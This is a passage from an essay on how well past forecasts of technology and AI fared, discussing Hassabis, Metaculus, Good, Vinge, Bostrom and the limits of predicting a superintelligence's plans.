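The members who gave high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025, he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about twenty months after his remark. Mayland said that the remark influenced his forecast more than anything else, and that he had to decide how seriously to take it. The panel could have done better by believing Hassabis, but technology executives have also made many confident forecasts that failed.

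Other forecasters were also surprised. A small group on the forecasting site Metaculus considered a stricter version, which required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish its proof. Their median date in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is December 2035. On a question posted there by isinlor (2020), forecasters at one point gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem.

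### Good and Vinge in hindsight

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1970 he expected one by about 1994. Both dates were too early. He did better in predicting that the machine would be a huge artificial neural network, as the systems that now come closest to his description are.

But Good also thought the designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells store memories and meanings. The makers of today's language models didn't need such a theory. They trained large networks on enormous amounts of text and improved them through practice, and they still can't fully explain how the networks store what they have learned.

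Vinge forecast in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, which could still come true. He gave dates rather than saying "the next thirty years" because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

Vinge was right that automation would take over increasingly skilled work and that people were underestimating the internet. But he thought it would probably be much easier to amplify human minds, for example through better connections between people and computers, than to build a superhuman AI. So far AI has advanced much faster. Vinge also suggested letting teams of humans and programs play in chess tournaments. Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, but programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

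Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, and machines were never going to become superhumanly intelligent, improvements in computer hardware might start to level off in the early 2000s. The speed of individual processors did level off soon afterwards, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers put more processors side by side instead, and neural networks turned out to run very well on such chips. Someone who applied Vinge's test in 2006 might have given up on AI a few years before it began to improve rapidly.

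### Direction, date and content

People seem to have been better at predicting the direction of computing than when advances would come. The Dartmouth group, Good and Vinge all expected machines to take over more kinds of thinking, and machines have done so. The Dartmouth group and Good were much too early, while the forecasters of 2022 and most of the 2025 panel expected slower progress than occurred. *Futurism's Track Record* recommends giving wide date ranges for innovations and looking at trends in their inputs instead of only counting years.

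None of these studies graded direction separately, though, and direction is easier to get right by luck than timing, because a technology can only improve, get worse or stay about the same, but it could arrive in any of a hundred years. Forecasts of direction also fail when a trend ends. Clarke and Heinlein expected too much of space travel because they were writing while rockets were improving quickly. The writer Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean long before the year 2000.

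Forecasters had the most trouble with content, meaning how a technology would work and what people would do with it. In 1998, Dixon correctly predicted that phone calls would become much cheaper, and concluded that most households in rich countries would have several phone numbers by 2005. People got mobile phones, as he had also predicted, but many gave up their home line. Hassabis did unusually well on content, but he was describing work already under way.

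### Degrees of predictability

Some people conclude from this record that planners should do without prediction. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz have argued that preparing for the future takes knowledge, the ability to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom replies that all of these rely on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply later. Building a resilient institution requires some idea of what it will have to withstand.

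Bostrom argues that predictability comes in degrees. Someone who can rule out a single scenario, or who has good reason to think one outcome more likely than another, already knows something about the future. The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. It may be impossible to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out but easy to say where she will be after five hours, though only if we know her destination.

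Bostrom also thinks that people can foresee what will become possible better than what anyone will do with it. He suggests that if research continues, people will eventually gain every important basic ability that some possible technology could provide. Exploratory engineering can identify some of those abilities in advance. He admits that this could be false, for example if physical law permits some technology that is too difficult for anyone ever to develop. Even if it is true, people may not keep using every ability they gain. Airlines, for example, began flying passengers faster than sound in the 1970s and stopped in 2003.

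### When the maker is a machine

Forecasts about a superintelligence may be further off than the forecasts in this record. Asimov could guess that people would want to read books on their phones because he was a person who read books. A superintelligence might share none of our tastes and have no reason to announce its plans as Hassabis did. Popper's argument that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge applies to its discoveries as much as to ours.

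Faster research could also make forecasts go out of date sooner. Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts were about half right after ten years and mostly wrong after twenty. Suppose forecasts are useful for about ten years when humans do the research. If machines did the same research fifty times as fast, similar forecasts would be useful for about ten weeks. Forecasters would also have less time to notice and correct their mistakes.

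Other sources of error might matter less. People have not landed on Mars partly because governments chose to spend their money on other things. A single machine with stable goals and ample resources might carry out its plans more consistently than a series of governments. Someone who knew those goals might then predict its projects better than Clarke predicted the space programme, but the machine's consistency would be little help to someone who did not know them.
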